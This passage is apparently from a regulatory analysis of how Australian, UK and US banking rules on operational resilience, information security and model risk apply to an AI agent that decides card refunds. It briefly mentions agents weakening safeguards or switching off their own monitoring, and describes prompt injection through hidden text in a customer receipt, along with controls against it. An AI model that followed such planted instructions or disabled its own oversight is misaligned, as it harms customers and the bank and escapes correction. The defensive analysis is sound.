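Yet the silent fault could easily do more harm than the outage. A one-day outage delays 4,000 decisions, but most of those customers eventually get the right answer. The silent fault takes 34 days to affect as many people, and all of them get the wrong answer. Customers who receive money by mistake have little reason to complain, and some of those wrongly refused will assume the bank was right.

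The UK wording comes closer to covering this problem. The PRA states that a service which continues but "has insufficient integrity is not within the impact tolerance", and it expects firms to test for loss of integrity as well as availability. On a generous reading, the refund service would be in breach once the fault had lasted longer than the time limit, even if nobody had noticed.

Under that reading, the bank must decide how much integrity is sufficient. The agent was already getting 1% of cases wrong, and the PRA gives no error rate at which a working service becomes a disrupted one. Another difficulty is that the passage appears in guidance on testing the resources behind a service, and elsewhere the PRA's example of an integrity problem is unreliable data. In the silent fault, the data can be sound while the agent draws the wrong conclusion from it. The FCA's guidance has the same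 problem, because the FCA tells firms to consider any loss of data integrity when they set a tolerance. That fits a prompt injection that changes a $48 purchase to $480 much better than it fits a misread policy.

The FCA also tells firms to consider how much money clients could lose, which would cover wrongful refusals whatever their cause. But this is one of ten factors, and the firm decides how much weight to give it. Under the PRA's test, a large bank could lose $14,400 a day for years without any threat to its safety and soundness.

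### Whether the broader duties fill the gap

Tolerances are only one part of CPS 230, which also requires a bank to manage all its operational risks, including those from technology, data and changes to its systems. The bank must assess how a new technology affects those risks, put controls in place, test them regularly, and identify and record incidents and near misses. These duties apply to the refund agent from its first wrong decision. If APRA found material weaknesses, it could order an independent review, require the bank to fix them, require it to hold more capital, or impose conditions on the bank's licence.

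This reply is right about what the law covers. A bank that introduced the refund agent and never checked its decisions would breach CPS 230, and APRA would not need a new rule to say so. But the broader duties set no point at which the bank has to act. With a 24-hour limit, everyone in the bank knows when an outage has become unacceptable. By contrast, banks decide for themselves how often to test their controls, so one might check 200 decisions every day and another 50 each quarter. Both could defend their choice, particularly when the agent can pay at most $500 on a claim.

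CPS 230 does offer a way to be more exact, because it requires a firm to support its risk appetite (the amount of risk it is willing to take) with indicators and limits. A bank could therefore set a limit of 2% on wrong decisions and decide in advance what happens when the agent exceeds it. APRA already encourages something like this in its letter, where it expects boards to oversee an AI strategy with clearly defined triggers for action when AI is "not operating as expected". The letter does not mention error rates or specify the triggers.

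APRA could close most of the gap by stating in guidance that a firm using an agent in a critical operation should set a limit on the agent's error rate. If it wanted a binding duty, it could amend CPS 230 to add accuracy to the three existing tolerances. Neither step would need new legislation. UK firms could already set such a limit under the current rules. A tolerance of "no more than 2% of decisions wrong for longer than 24 hours" meets the PRA's requirements because it includes a measure of time.

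One model update can affect every decision the agent makes, whereas 89 clerks are unlikely to become four times as error-prone overnight. This is a reason to set an accuracy limit for the agent even though regulators have never required a tolerance for clerks' mistakes. A reasonable objection is that tolerances exist for severe disruption, and $14,400 a day is a minor loss for a large bank. That is probably correct for refunds, but at an insurer whose agent decided 4,000 claims a day averaging $12,000 each, the same rise in errors could cost $1.44 million a day.

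The practical difficulty is measuring the error rate, which does not show up on a monitoring screen as an outage does. Someone has to check a sample of decisions, and how quickly they find the fault depends on the size of the sample.

This also affects how a bank should test its plans. The PRA tells firms to concentrate on response and recovery rather than on preventing incidents, and a typical exercise begins with an announcement that something has failed. An exercise for a silent fault has to begin before anyone has noticed the fault. The bank could put a deliberately worsened agent into a copy of the service without telling the people who monitor it, then count the days until someone activates the continuity plan.

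### Stopping an agent part-way through its work

Once the bank discovers the fault, it has to decide whether to switch the agent off. In the UK, the PRA accepts that continuing a service can do more harm than suspending it, and the FCA says a firm should generally not stay within its tolerance if doing so would increase the risk of harm to clients.

The bank's incentives are less helpful, because switching the agent off turns a silent fault into an outage. The bank then starts using up its 24-hour limit and has to find 89 people to handle cases by hand, whereas leaving the agent on breaches no time limit. Leaving it on may also be cheaper. Handling every case by hand takes 667 hours, so if a clerk costs the bank more than about $21.60 an hour, the clerks cost more than the $14,400 of wrong refunds they would prevent. If the extra errors are instead honest customers turned away, leaving the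 agent on saves the bank money.

As a middle option, the bank could let the agent continue to prepare cases while clerks approve each payment. At two minutes a case, this takes 133 hours of clerks' time a day instead of 667. It works only if the clerks catch the mistakes, and they would also have to review refusals if those were part of the fault.

Stopping the agent partway through a claim can also lead to a duplicate payment, a problem that does not arise when a website goes down. The agent pays a successful claim before it writes to the customer and records its reasons. If the bank stops it between those steps, the customer has the money but the case looks unfinished, so the bank may pay again when the agent restarts or a clerk takes over.

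How much this matters depends on how long cases stay open. If disputes arrive evenly over 24 hours and each takes the agent three minutes, about eight are in progress at any moment, and one clerk could check them against the ledger in a morning. If each case stays open for two days while the agent waits for a merchant to reply, 8,000 are in progress.

Fairly ordinary engineering can deal with most of the danger. The bank can give each dispute a payment reference that the payment system will accept only once, and keep a record of completed steps outside the agent. It should also stop the agent by withdrawing its access to the payment system, because the model might misinterpret an instruction to stop. OpenAI's agents have already misread routine instructions as permission to weaken safeguards. To check these measures, the bank could stop a test copy of the agent at random points in hundreds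 of cases, restart it, and look for missing or duplicate payments.

No rule in CPS 230 or the UK framework specifically requires such a test. The FCA's five scenarios include the loss of technology, but a firm can rehearse that by assuming the agent is absent. Regulators have shown some interest in shutting down trading systems, which can leave a firm with half-completed positions. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026) reported in July that the Bank was considering ways to halt such systems.

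UK stress tests are starting to cover AI, but mostly risks other than an agent's own errors. Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that in January a committee of MPs urged the FCA and the Bank to run AI-specific tests to prepare firms for market shocks set off by automated systems. The committee accused the regulators of a "wait and see" approach, a description that the Bank's deputy governor, Breeden (2026), rejected in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. By November the Bank had decided to include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 operational resilience stress test. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) says the test will examine how firms respond to sophisticated cyber incidents and the disruption that follows. This should show whether banks can cope when an attacker takes a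 service down, but it may reveal little about whether they can cope with an agent that has been sending payments to the wrong people for a month.

APRA could already require a more relevant exercise. CPS 230 lets it choose a scenario that a firm, or a class of firms, must include in a business continuity exercise. It could tell every large bank that uses an AI agent in a critical operation to rehearse a fault that triggers no alert, a shutdown in the middle of the working day and a week of manual processing.

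## Information security and access rights: CPS 234 and its UK and US counterparts

Continuity plans matter once a service has failed, while information security rules aim to stop people from misusing a firm's systems and data. The security rules work better against a hacker with a stolen password than against a customer whose receipt contains hidden instructions, because the AI agent that reads the receipt already has permission to pay.

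### What CPS 234 requires

APRA defines information security in CPS 234 as preserving the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information assets. Confidentiality means that only those with authority have access, and availability means that assets are usable when needed. Integrity, which matters most for an agent that pays people, means "completeness, accuracy and freedom from unauthorised change or usage".

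A firm first classifies all its information assets by criticality (the potential impact of losing availability) and sensitivity (the potential impact of losing confidentiality or integrity). It must consider harm to customers as well as to itself, so a bank cannot give the refund agent a low rating just because it could afford the losses. Many firms wanted the standard to cover only material assets, but APRA refused in *Information security* (2018), its response to 39 submissions, because an attacker can use an apparently unimportant asset to reach an important one. APRA let each firm choose its own classification method.

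The firm must then apply controls in proportion to the threats, the asset's rating, the stage of its life cycle and the potential consequences of an incident. It must be able to detect incidents, and it must test its response plans every year. Independent specialists must test the controls, and more often where threats change quickly or the firm often changes the asset. Internal audit must review the design of the controls and whether they work in practice.

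These duties also apply to assets that a supplier manages. The firm must assess the supplier's security capability and the design of its controls. If the firm relies on the supplier's own tests, it must judge whether they are thorough and frequent enough. APRA confirmed in 2018 that the duties extend to a supplier's subcontractors.

### Why the refund agent is an information asset

The definition of an information asset includes data as well as software, so CPS 234 covers every part of the refund agent.

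| Part of the agent | Type of asset | What a compromise could do |
|---|---|---|
| The program and its payment tool | Software | Send payments the bank never intended |
| Its instructions, including the refund policy | Data | Change every decision |
| Its shared notes on past cases | Data | Carry one bad instruction into later cases |
| Its passwords and access keys | Data | Let someone else use the agent's rights |
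| The supplier's model | Software that an outside party manages | Change decisions without any action by the bank |

The model is the least certain of these, because the supplier owns it and also serves other customers. But the definition does not mention ownership, and APRA wrote in 2018 that firms should understand all the information assets they rely on.

A bank can classify the parts separately or treat them as one asset. In *CPG 234 Information Security* (2019), the non-binding guide to the standard, APRA expects a combined asset to take the highest rating of any of its parts. A bank that rates the parts separately might mistakenly give the shared notes a low rating because they look like simple reminders, but an instruction planted in one note could reach every copy of the agent.

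### Giving an agent an identity

Access control identifies the person or program acting, then checks whether they have the right to take that action. APRA's guide has applied this to software as well as people since 2019. In it, APRA expects firms to identify each program uniquely, log its actions, and give it only the access it needs for only as long as it needs it ("least privilege").

Firms can nevertheless fail to adapt these controls to AI agents, as APRA found in late 2025. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes this problem in a deployment of agents that checked the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product. The access management systems had no process for matching an agent's permissions to its task, so the agents ran on general software accounts with far more access than any task required. Access reviews later found permissions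 that no role justified, because the systems were built for employees with job descriptions.

A clerk can keep the same access for years while in the same job, and a manager can review it every quarter. If the refund agent spends three minutes on a dispute, it needs that customer's records for only three minutes. Applied literally, APRA's guidance would mean giving the agent a separate credential for each dispute, which expires when the case closes. Each copy of the agent also needs its own identity, because if eight copies share one account, the log won't show which of them made a payment.

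In its April letter, APRA expects strong management of privileged access and "controls over agentic and autonomous workflows". The law firm Clayton Utz argues in *APRA's AI letter* that the letter's expectations go materially beyond the wording of CPS 230 and CPS 234. The letter is more specific, but for access rights the difference in substance is small, because CPS 234 already requires controls that match the threats to an asset. A bank that let its refund agent access every customer's account at any time would struggle to defend that under the 2019 text.

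### When the agent already has permission

Suppose a fraudster submits a receipt containing a hidden instruction for the refund agent to approve the claim. The agent logs in with its own credential, opens the correct customer's record and pays $480 with its usual tool. No login fails, and the agent bypasses no access control. Computer scientists call this the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone without authority tricks a program into misusing the authority it has.

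CPS 234 covers this attack because the fraudster has used the bank's agent without authority, and integrity under the standard includes freedom from unauthorised usage. APRA's letter also lists prompt injection, data leakage and the manipulation of autonomous agents among the common ways to attack AI systems. But access control, one of the main protections firms use to comply, checks the agent's rights, not the source of its instructions.

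Under APRA's guide, software should keep working as intended even when it receives erroneous input, but current foundation models don't do this reliably when the input is hostile. The guide also says a firm would typically allow a new technology into live use if the industry has generally agreed on controls for it, or if the firm's other controls reduce the remaining risk to a level it accepts. Because no defence against prompt injection is fully reliable, a bank would have to justify the refund agent mainly by the controls around it.

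### What the controls would stop

Least privilege helps more when the bank defines the agent's rights precisely. If the payment tool can send up to $500 to any account, a prompt injection could make the agent pay a stranger. A narrower tool would refund only recorded purchases, to the card used, up to the original price. An instruction to refund $480 on a $48 purchase would then fail. A credential limited to a single dispute would also prevent the agent from copying another customer's details into its reply.

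Even the narrowest refund tool would let the agent refund a genuine $480 purchase to a customer who has no right to the money, because the agent needs the same permission to pay honest customers.

The $500 limit caps each payment but not the total. At a 70% approval rate, the agent normally pays 2,800 refunds a day, worth $336,000. If an attack made it approve all 4,000 disputes at $500 each, it would pay out $2 million without exceeding the limit. A daily ceiling of $400,000 would prevent that, but a fraudster could stay well below it. For example, fifty accounts each claiming $480 a week would take $24,000, or about 1% of the agent's weekly payments. A cap on each customer's refunds would do more to stop this. The bank should also apply the $500 limit to the whole dispute, so that the agent cannot avoid it by splitting a payment.

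Separate approval helps only if the approver has independent evidence. A clerk who reads only the agent's summary will see an ordinary claim, because the injection has shaped the summary too. Opening the receipt gives the clerk a better chance of noticing that it does not support the claim, even if the injected text is invisible on the screen. A second AI system that reads the same receipt might follow the same instruction. If clerks approve only refunds above $300, fraudsters will learn to claim $299, so the bank would also need to check some smaller refunds at random. APRA's guide recommends a two-person rule for a firm's most sensitive assets, such as encryption keys and card databases, but a bank could reasonably decide that this does not extend to a $120 refund.

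Logging can help the bank find similar payments, although it does not stop the original one. An ordinary access log would show an authorised agent making an authorised payment, so to uncover the attack, the bank also has to keep the documents the agent read and link them to the refund. Once staff find one doctored receipt, they can search other cases for the same wording.

A bank can also separate reading from acting. Guda and colleagues describe a system in which one stage extracted the required fields from each document, and the model never saw the raw text. The refund agent could likewise receive only the merchant, date and amount from a receipt. A hidden instruction to approve the claim would probably never reach the agent, although Guda and colleagues accept that a crafted value in one of the fields still could. But the agent could no longer weigh unusual evidence, such as a letter from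 the merchant.

CPS 234's testing duty suits this threat quite well. In its guide, APRA expects firms to test controls throughout the year if those controls protect assets exposed to environments the firm does not control, including connections to customers. The refund agent is exposed in this way because it reads customers' text all day. In its letter, APRA reports gaps in the scope of firms' security testing for AI, and even a test that finds no failures can miss a real weakness if it is small. If a bank tries 100 independent injections and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 0.3% would take about 1,000 failed attacks. The result would still apply only to attacks like those tested, and only until the supplier changes the model.

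### Matching threats to legal duties

Guda and colleagues also tried to connect research on attacks with the law. They took six kinds of threat from earlier studies, including prompt injection, weak control of agents' identities, poor records and the abuse of tools, and matched them to duties under US consumer credit law, the EU's AI Act and data protection law, and 2026 guidance from FINRA, which oversees US brokers. From these duties they derived five rules for a running system, including that agents have only the tool access they need and that every action stays linked to its case. They then proved that checking a case's records can determine whether the system followed all five.

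A US lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the reasons it actually relied on. If a prompt injection changes the decision, the stated reasons may be wrong, and the lender may have broken the law even though nobody has stolen anything. Blocking the next attack would not correct letters already sent, so the lender must also be able to reconstruct each decision.

The most consequential failures in the deployment involved no attacker. An outdated policy remained in the document store, so the system kept requiring extra checks for customers who no longer needed them. Staff also could not trace the system's logs of tool use to individual cases. Guda and colleagues report that internal audit, not simulated attacks, identified these problems. This supports CPS 234's requirement for internal audit alongside security testing.

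The study describes a single deployment, reported by people who helped build it, so it cannot show how common these failures are. The proof covers compliance with the five rules, not resistance to attack, and the mapping covers only US and EU law. Still, the study's findings on excessive permissions are consistent with what APRA found at much larger firms.

### Regulators' focus on attackers who use AI

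Recent official work on AI and security deals much more with criminals who use AI than with agents that firms run. In June and July 2026, APRA and the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the country's conduct regulator, held nine roundtables with more than 600 people from over 380 organisations. APRA and ASIC's *Resilience at Frontier AI Speed* (2026) warns of "unintended actions and outcomes" from autonomous agents, but its main themes are cyber defences, slow decisions during a crisis and shared suppliers. It counts identity and access controls among the fundamentals and refers firms to CPS 234 and to government guidance on adopting agents carefully. It also suggests that boards ask whether the firm has made its key shutdown decisions before an incident begins, a question that applies directly to the refund agent. APRA's corporate plan for 2026–27 also focuses on AI-enabled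 cyber threats.

The UK has no single binding standard equivalent to CPS 234. Firms' security duties come mainly from broader rules on systems, controls and operational resilience. In May 2026, the FCA, Bank of England and Treasury issued a joint statement on advanced AI models and cyber resilience. The statement described access management as essential to limiting what such a model could attack, according to FinTech Global's *UK regulators warn firms on AI-driven cyber risks* (2026).

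On 19 November, the PRA, FCA and Bank of England published "effective practices" on AI and cyber risk alongside draft guidance on cyber resilience, which is open for comment until 26 February 2027. Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026) reports that the practices are non-binding and separate from the regulators' formal expectations. Investment Week's *UK regulators set cyberattack expectations as incidents rise* (2026) describes the draft guidance as helping firms prepare for and recover from attacks.

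The regulators' main concern is that AI can let attackers exploit a software flaw within hours or days instead of weeks or months. They want firms to move from periodic patching to "exposure management", a continuous search for misconfigurations and other weaknesses that starts with the systems outsiders can reach. Outsiders can reach the refund agent, and excessive permissions are a misconfiguration, so exposure management would help. Faster patching would help less, because no patch reliably removes a model's susceptibility to prompt injection.

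Two of the regulators' cautions about using AI for defence apply equally to the refund agent. The first is that advanced AI can give different results when it repeats the same assessment. An agent that resists an injection once may therefore follow it the next time, so a single successful test is weak evidence of security. The second is that human oversight should be "capable of changing outcomes", which a clerk who approves a summary every few seconds is unlikely to provide.

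### What the US guidelines add

The closest US counterpart for banks is the Interagency Guidelines Establishing Information Security Standards. Federal banking regulators issued them in 2001 under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a law that requires financial firms to protect customers' information. The guidelines require a bank to have a written security programme, assess foreseeable threats, oversee its service providers and report to its board at least once a year.

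The guidelines protect only customer information and the systems that handle it, whereas CPS 234 covers every information asset. They cover the refund agent because it works with customer information. SR 26-2's exclusion of agentic AI does not change this, because the exclusion applies only to guidance on model risk.

The guidelines also list specific measures that a bank must consider and adopt where appropriate. These include dual control, which requires two people to complete a sensitive action, and segregation of duties, which stops one person from controlling a whole process. CPS 234 names neither. A bank could apply the same idea to the refund agent by letting it recommend a refund and having a separate system check the refund against the ledger before releasing the money. But the regulators wrote the list with people in mind. It refers to access by "authorized individuals" and includes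 background checks on employees, which have no obvious equivalent for an agent.

### Mistakes without an attacker

CPS 234 defines an information security incident as an actual or potential compromise of information security, without mentioning an attacker. APRA describes the standard's purpose as resilience against incidents "including cyber-attacks", which implies there are other kinds. APRA's guide also lists user error, system malfunction and malicious intent as possible causes of a disastrous loss of data.

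Good arguments support a narrower reading. The guide's examples of incidents are malware, data breaches, stolen credentials and hacking. CPS 234 defines a vulnerability as a weakness that could be "exploited", which suggests that somebody exploits it. APRA also treats information security, IT risk and operational risk as separate but complementary disciplines. If every software error were a security incident, that distinction would mean little, and security teams would spend much of their time on ordinary bugs.

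The wording of CPS 234 supports treating some unprompted errors as incidents. An agent that pays without a required approval, opens another customer's file or switches off its own monitoring has used a system without authority, even if nobody told it to. If it pays two refunds but records only one, the bank's records are no longer complete or accurate. Both are losses of integrity as the standard defines it.

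A misread refund policy is different, because the agent uses only the rights it has and the ledger is accurate. CPS 230 is the more natural rule for this mistake. It could be argued that the agent itself has lost "accuracy", but the term fits records much better than judgements. The classification matters because CPS 234 has its own requirements for response plans and for notifying APRA. APRA could settle the question by adding examples involving agents to its 2019 guide, without changing the standard.

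A bank that discovers 120 extra wrong refunds a day may not know at first whether a model update or a fraudster caused them. APRA explains in its guide that the definition of a security incident includes "potential" compromises because firms often learn of an incident through an event they still have to investigate, such as a customer complaint. The bank should therefore treat an unexplained run of wrong refunds as a security incident until it has ruled out an attack.

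## Validating models under US and UK model risk guidance

The bank has to notice 120 extra wrong refunds a day before it can act, whether a fraudster or a model update causes them. Banks already check credit scores and other statistical models for errors, and regulators have published guidance on how to do it. Much of the method would work for the refund agent, but US regulators have excluded AI agents from their guidance, and the main UK statement applies only to certain banks.

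### How SR 11-7 worked

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7 together in 2011. It defined a model as a quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into quantitative estimates, such as credit scores.

A bank first entered the model in an inventory. A standard entry includes the model's purpose, inputs, outputs, importance and validation status, according to *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026).

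The OCC (2011) named three elements of sound validation: conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. To judge conceptual soundness, a reviewer asks whether the model's design makes sense, for instance whether data from boom years can predict defaults in a recession. Outcomes analysis compares predictions with results. If a model gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 3% chance of default, about 30 of them should default. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still works as customers and markets change.

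The guiding principle was "effective challenge", which the Federal Reserve described as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. Effective challenge depends on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the launch has the wrong incentives, and a junior analyst may find a serious flaw but lack the influence to get it fixed. Banks also had to manage model risk in aggregate, because several models can share the same bad assumption.

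Narayanan and Nagaraj point out that this method relies on a model staying the same between checks. A bank that validated a credit-scoring model in March could expect to be using the same one in June unless its own staff had changed it. The bank using the refund agent can't assume that, because the supplier may have updated the underlying model.

### What SR 26-2 changed

On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve published as *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The guidance defines only "complex" quantitative methods as models, excluding simple arithmetic, such as spreadsheet sums, and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them.

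The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A smaller bank may still need it if its models are unusually numerous or complex, or if its activities go beyond traditional community banking.

The guidance is not enforceable in itself, and it is flexible about validation. A bank would generally validate a model before first using it, but an urgent business need can justify earlier use with tighter limits or closer monitoring. The rigour of the review matters, not where the reviewers sit in the organisation.

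In a footnote, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI models from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving." The guidance still covers other kinds of AI, which could split the refund process in an odd way. If the agent consults a machine-learning model that scores each claim for fraud, the guidance would cover that model, which moves no money, but not the agent that decides whether to pay.

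Deleting the footnote might not be enough to bring the refund agent back under the guidance. The agent reads a merchant's letter and decides whether a customer deserves a refund, which isn't obviously a "quantitative estimate". SR 11-7 had the same limitation, so banks could already argue about whether such a system was a model.

The OCC's bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the model risk booklet from the agency's examiners' handbook. It said the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future", covering banks' use of generative and agentic AI. In July, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned. The agencies appear not to have issued it by early December.

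### A gap or a deliberate pause

Critics see the exclusion as a gap. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that it leaves bankers to resolve many concerns about agents themselves. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that the exclusion has made it harder for regulators to discuss agents with banks and compare them across firms. It predicts that if a serious incident occurs before there is a shared framework, regulators will respond with poorly calibrated rules. Hsu used to run the OCC, so he knows how regulators respond to a crisis. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the agencies.

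The other reading is that the agencies declined to set standards that the technology might soon make obsolete. Bankers had used SR 11-7 for fifteen years, but a test designed for the agents of early 2026 might not last nearly as long. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* stresses that banks must still deal with the risks. According to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, expects other risk management and governance practices to support the use of agents. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners have tools they can use.

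The agencies' stated reason supports the second reading. It made sense in April but has become less convincing as months have passed without the promised request for information. Other official work also suggests that regulators can write about agents without permanently fixing the details. In September, the umbrella group for state bank regulators published questions and risk tiers for examining AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, including many below the $30 billion guideline.

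In November, the OCC gave its examiners a framework, *Super Intelligence* (2026), named after the US government's new term for AI. It mainly concerns generative and agentic systems, and the OCC calls it a "living document". A bank may classify a system by the consequences of failure and how much authority it has, not by how advanced it is. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. On that basis, the refund agent would deserve more scrutiny than a more advanced model that helps staff write memos.

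The OCC also sees some use for model risk principles with agents, although SR 26-2 does not apply them there. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), these principles "may be instructive" for validation and monitoring. Banks may adapt how often and how independently they test to account for varying outputs and a supplier's continuous updates. But the framework lists considerations for examiners and sets no expectations for banks, so banks still have no official standard for how much testing is enough.

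### The duties that still apply to US banks

Under SR 26-2, supervisors can still act against a bank if poor model risk management leads it to break the law or engage in unsafe or unsound practices. The footnote that excludes agents also says a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for any system the guidance doesn't cover.

Other rules apply to the refund agent whatever the bank calls it, including the information security guidelines, the federal rules on investigating disputed card payments and, where an agent makes credit decisions, fair-lending law. Guidance on managing suppliers also applies, though the agencies have proposed a replacement and extended the comment period in November, as the title of the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026) indicates.

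A bank that let the refund agent pay customers without testing it would therefore be taking a legal risk. The legal position is much less clear for a bank that tested the agent on 200 old disputes, found two errors and put it into use. An examiner might consider that careless, but the bank could reply that no regulator had asked for more.

### The UK's wider definition and narrower reach

The PRA's SS1/23 comes closer to covering the refund agent. It sets out five principles, which would apply as follows.

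| Principle | What the bank would do with the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Identify and classify models | List the agent and rate its importance and complexity |
| Govern model risk | Make a senior manager responsible for the overall framework |
| Control development and use | Test the agent, document it and manage changes |
| Validate independently | Have people who did not build the agent challenge it |
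| Reduce the remaining risk | Lower the payment limit or restrict the agent to simpler claims |

Several banks told the PRA that its proposed definition of a model was wider than the US one because it included qualitative outputs. The PRA replied in *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) that this was deliberate, and that it wanted to include AI systems such as those that recommend products to customers. A decision to approve or refuse a refund is also a qualitative output, so an agent that makes such decisions probably falls within the definition.

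The PRA also anticipated part of the problem with updates. It expects firms to manage the risk that a series of small recalibrations adds up to a material, untested change. It had in mind models that adjust themselves automatically, but a supplier's updates could accumulate in the same way. Five updates that each raise the refund agent's error rate by 0.6 percentage points would take it from 1% to 4%, though a bank might dismiss each one as immaterial.

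However, SS1/23 covers only banks with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. The PRA had proposed to include every bank, with simpler expectations for small ones, but narrowed the scope because it had not yet settled which banks would count as small. A bank's use of agents therefore does not affect whether SS1/23 applies. A fast-growing digital bank without that permission could give the refund agent to millions of customers and remain outside SS1/23. The bank would still have to manage its model risks under the PRA's general rules, and the PRA could extend SS1/23 without new legislation.

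Banks mostly like the UK approach. Of the 26 responses to the PRA's original proposal, 11 addressed AI, and these broadly agreed that the principles were sufficient. In October 2025, the PRA (2025) discussed AI under SS1/23 with 21 firms. At separate roundtables with the Bank of England late that year, several participants praised SS1/23 as pragmatic and most saw no need yet for detailed AI rules, though firms have an obvious interest in saying so.

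The firms' doubts about validation are stronger evidence because they concern the firms' own work. Several told the Bank that their traditional approach, which tries to understand how a model turns inputs into outputs, doesn't work well for complex generative and agentic systems and would not be sustainable as these spread. Some wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what a whole system can do.

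### Testing the refund agent before use

That shift makes sense for the refund agent. The bank using it can review the instructions, tools and limits for conceptual soundness, but cannot inspect how the supplier trained the model. The bank will have to get most of its evidence by running the agent on cases and checking the results.

Showing that a serious failure is rare takes many test cases. Suppose the bank wants to show that the agent reveals one customer's details to another in fewer than 1 in 10,000 disputes. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives a p of about 3/n, the highest failure rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence. To bring that below 1 in 10,000, the bank would need about 30,000 trials with no failures.

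This standard is not especially strict, since an agent that handles 4,000 disputes a day and fails in 1 of every 10,000 would leak about once every two and a half days. Yet an agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, would have only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a leak. After one leak, the bank would need about 47,000 trials in total to support the same claim.

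The bank could run the agent on copies of live disputes without letting it pay or reply to anyone. At the normal volume, 30,000 cases would take seven and a half days. Software could check whether a reply contained another customer's card number, but people might have to read the replies to find subtler leaks. Reading all 30,000 at ten minutes each would take 5,000 hours.

The trials also have to resemble the agent's real work. Testing it on thirty thousand versions of the same simple dispute would reveal little about how it handles difficult ones, and trials drawn from past disputes can't include kinds of fraud that haven't been invented yet.

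A model update may also invalidate the test result. If the supplier updated its model every month and the bank repeated the full test each time, the bank would spend a quarter of the year testing. It could reduce this burden by using controls outside the model to limit the worst failures, such as letting the agent access only one customer's records at a time.

Ordinary errors are far easier to test for. The bank could keep 1,000 past disputes with agreed answers and test every new version on them before using it. If an update raised the error rate from 1% to 4%, wrong answers would rise from about ten to about forty. An alarm set at twenty wrong answers would almost never miss that change, and it would rarely go off if the rate stayed at 1%. The test would work only if the cases included the kind of evidence that the new version misread and the bank knew about the update before it took effect.

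### Catching a fault during use

Some faults will get past any test, so the bank also needs to check decisions while the agent works. Suppose staff pick 50 disputes at random each day, decide them again from the original documents, and raise an alarm if the agent got three or more wrong. When the agent's error rate is 1%, this gives a false alarm on about 1.4% of days. If the rate rises to 4%, the alarm goes off on about 32% of days, and the bank has an 86% chance of catching the fault within five days.

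The table compares this with other schedules. It assumes that all 120 extra daily errors are wrong refunds costing $14,400, and that the fault begins at a random point between quarterly reviews.

| Cases checked | Alarm level | False alarms at 1% errors | Alarms at 4% errors | Average time to alarm | Average loss by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 a day | 3 errors | 1.4% of days | 32% of days | 3 days | $45,000 |
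| 200 a day | 6 errors | 1.6% of days | 81% of days | 1.2 days | $18,000 |
| 50 a quarter | 3 errors | 1.4% of reviews | 32% of reviews | 234 days | $3.4 million |
| 4,500 a quarter | 90 errors | Almost none | Almost all | 45 days | $650,000 |

The daily sample of 50 and the quarterly sample of 4,500 take the same work, but the bank that waits for the quarterly review loses about fourteen times as much. Checking 50 cases takes a little over eight hours, roughly one clerk's full-time job. Checking 200 a day would need more than three extra clerks and save an average of $27,000 each time a fault like this occurred. That might not be worthwhile for refunds, but it clearly would be for an agent deciding $12,000 insurance claims.

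APRA said in its April letter that firms weaken their oversight of AI by relying on point-in-time assurance, which describes a system only as it was on the day of the check. This matters more for an agent, which a supplier can update at any time, than for a credit-scoring model that stays the same for years.

A bank should also check some disputes with each type of merchant evidence. Suppose the fault affects only one type, which appears in 200 disputes a day. If all 120 extra errors fall in that group, more than half of those decisions are wrong, and checking ten of them would almost certainly expose the problem. A random sample of 50 from all disputes would contain only two or three such cases.

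Small samples are much worse at finding rare failures. If the agent leaks a customer's details once every 10,000 disputes, staff who check 50 of each day's 4,000 cases will find a leak about once every 200 days. Morrison Foerster notes that monitoring under the OCC's framework may cover average performance and infrequent events that could cause material harm. For the refund agent, monitoring for infrequent events would mean automatically comparing every payment with the ledger and scanning every reply, while people check a sample of decisions.

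### Keeping a record of something that keeps changing

A bank learns from sampling that the agent has become worse, but staff also need to know which version was running and what instructions and tools it had. Narayanan and Nagaraj argue that a conventional inventory cannot provide this information because its entries go out of date between reviews. An edit to the instructions can change an agent's purpose, and an update can invalidate earlier validation, without anyone at the bank recording a change to the model. The number of agents is also growing. Hsu and colleagues cite BNY, a US bank that reports 20,000 employees building agents on its internal platform.

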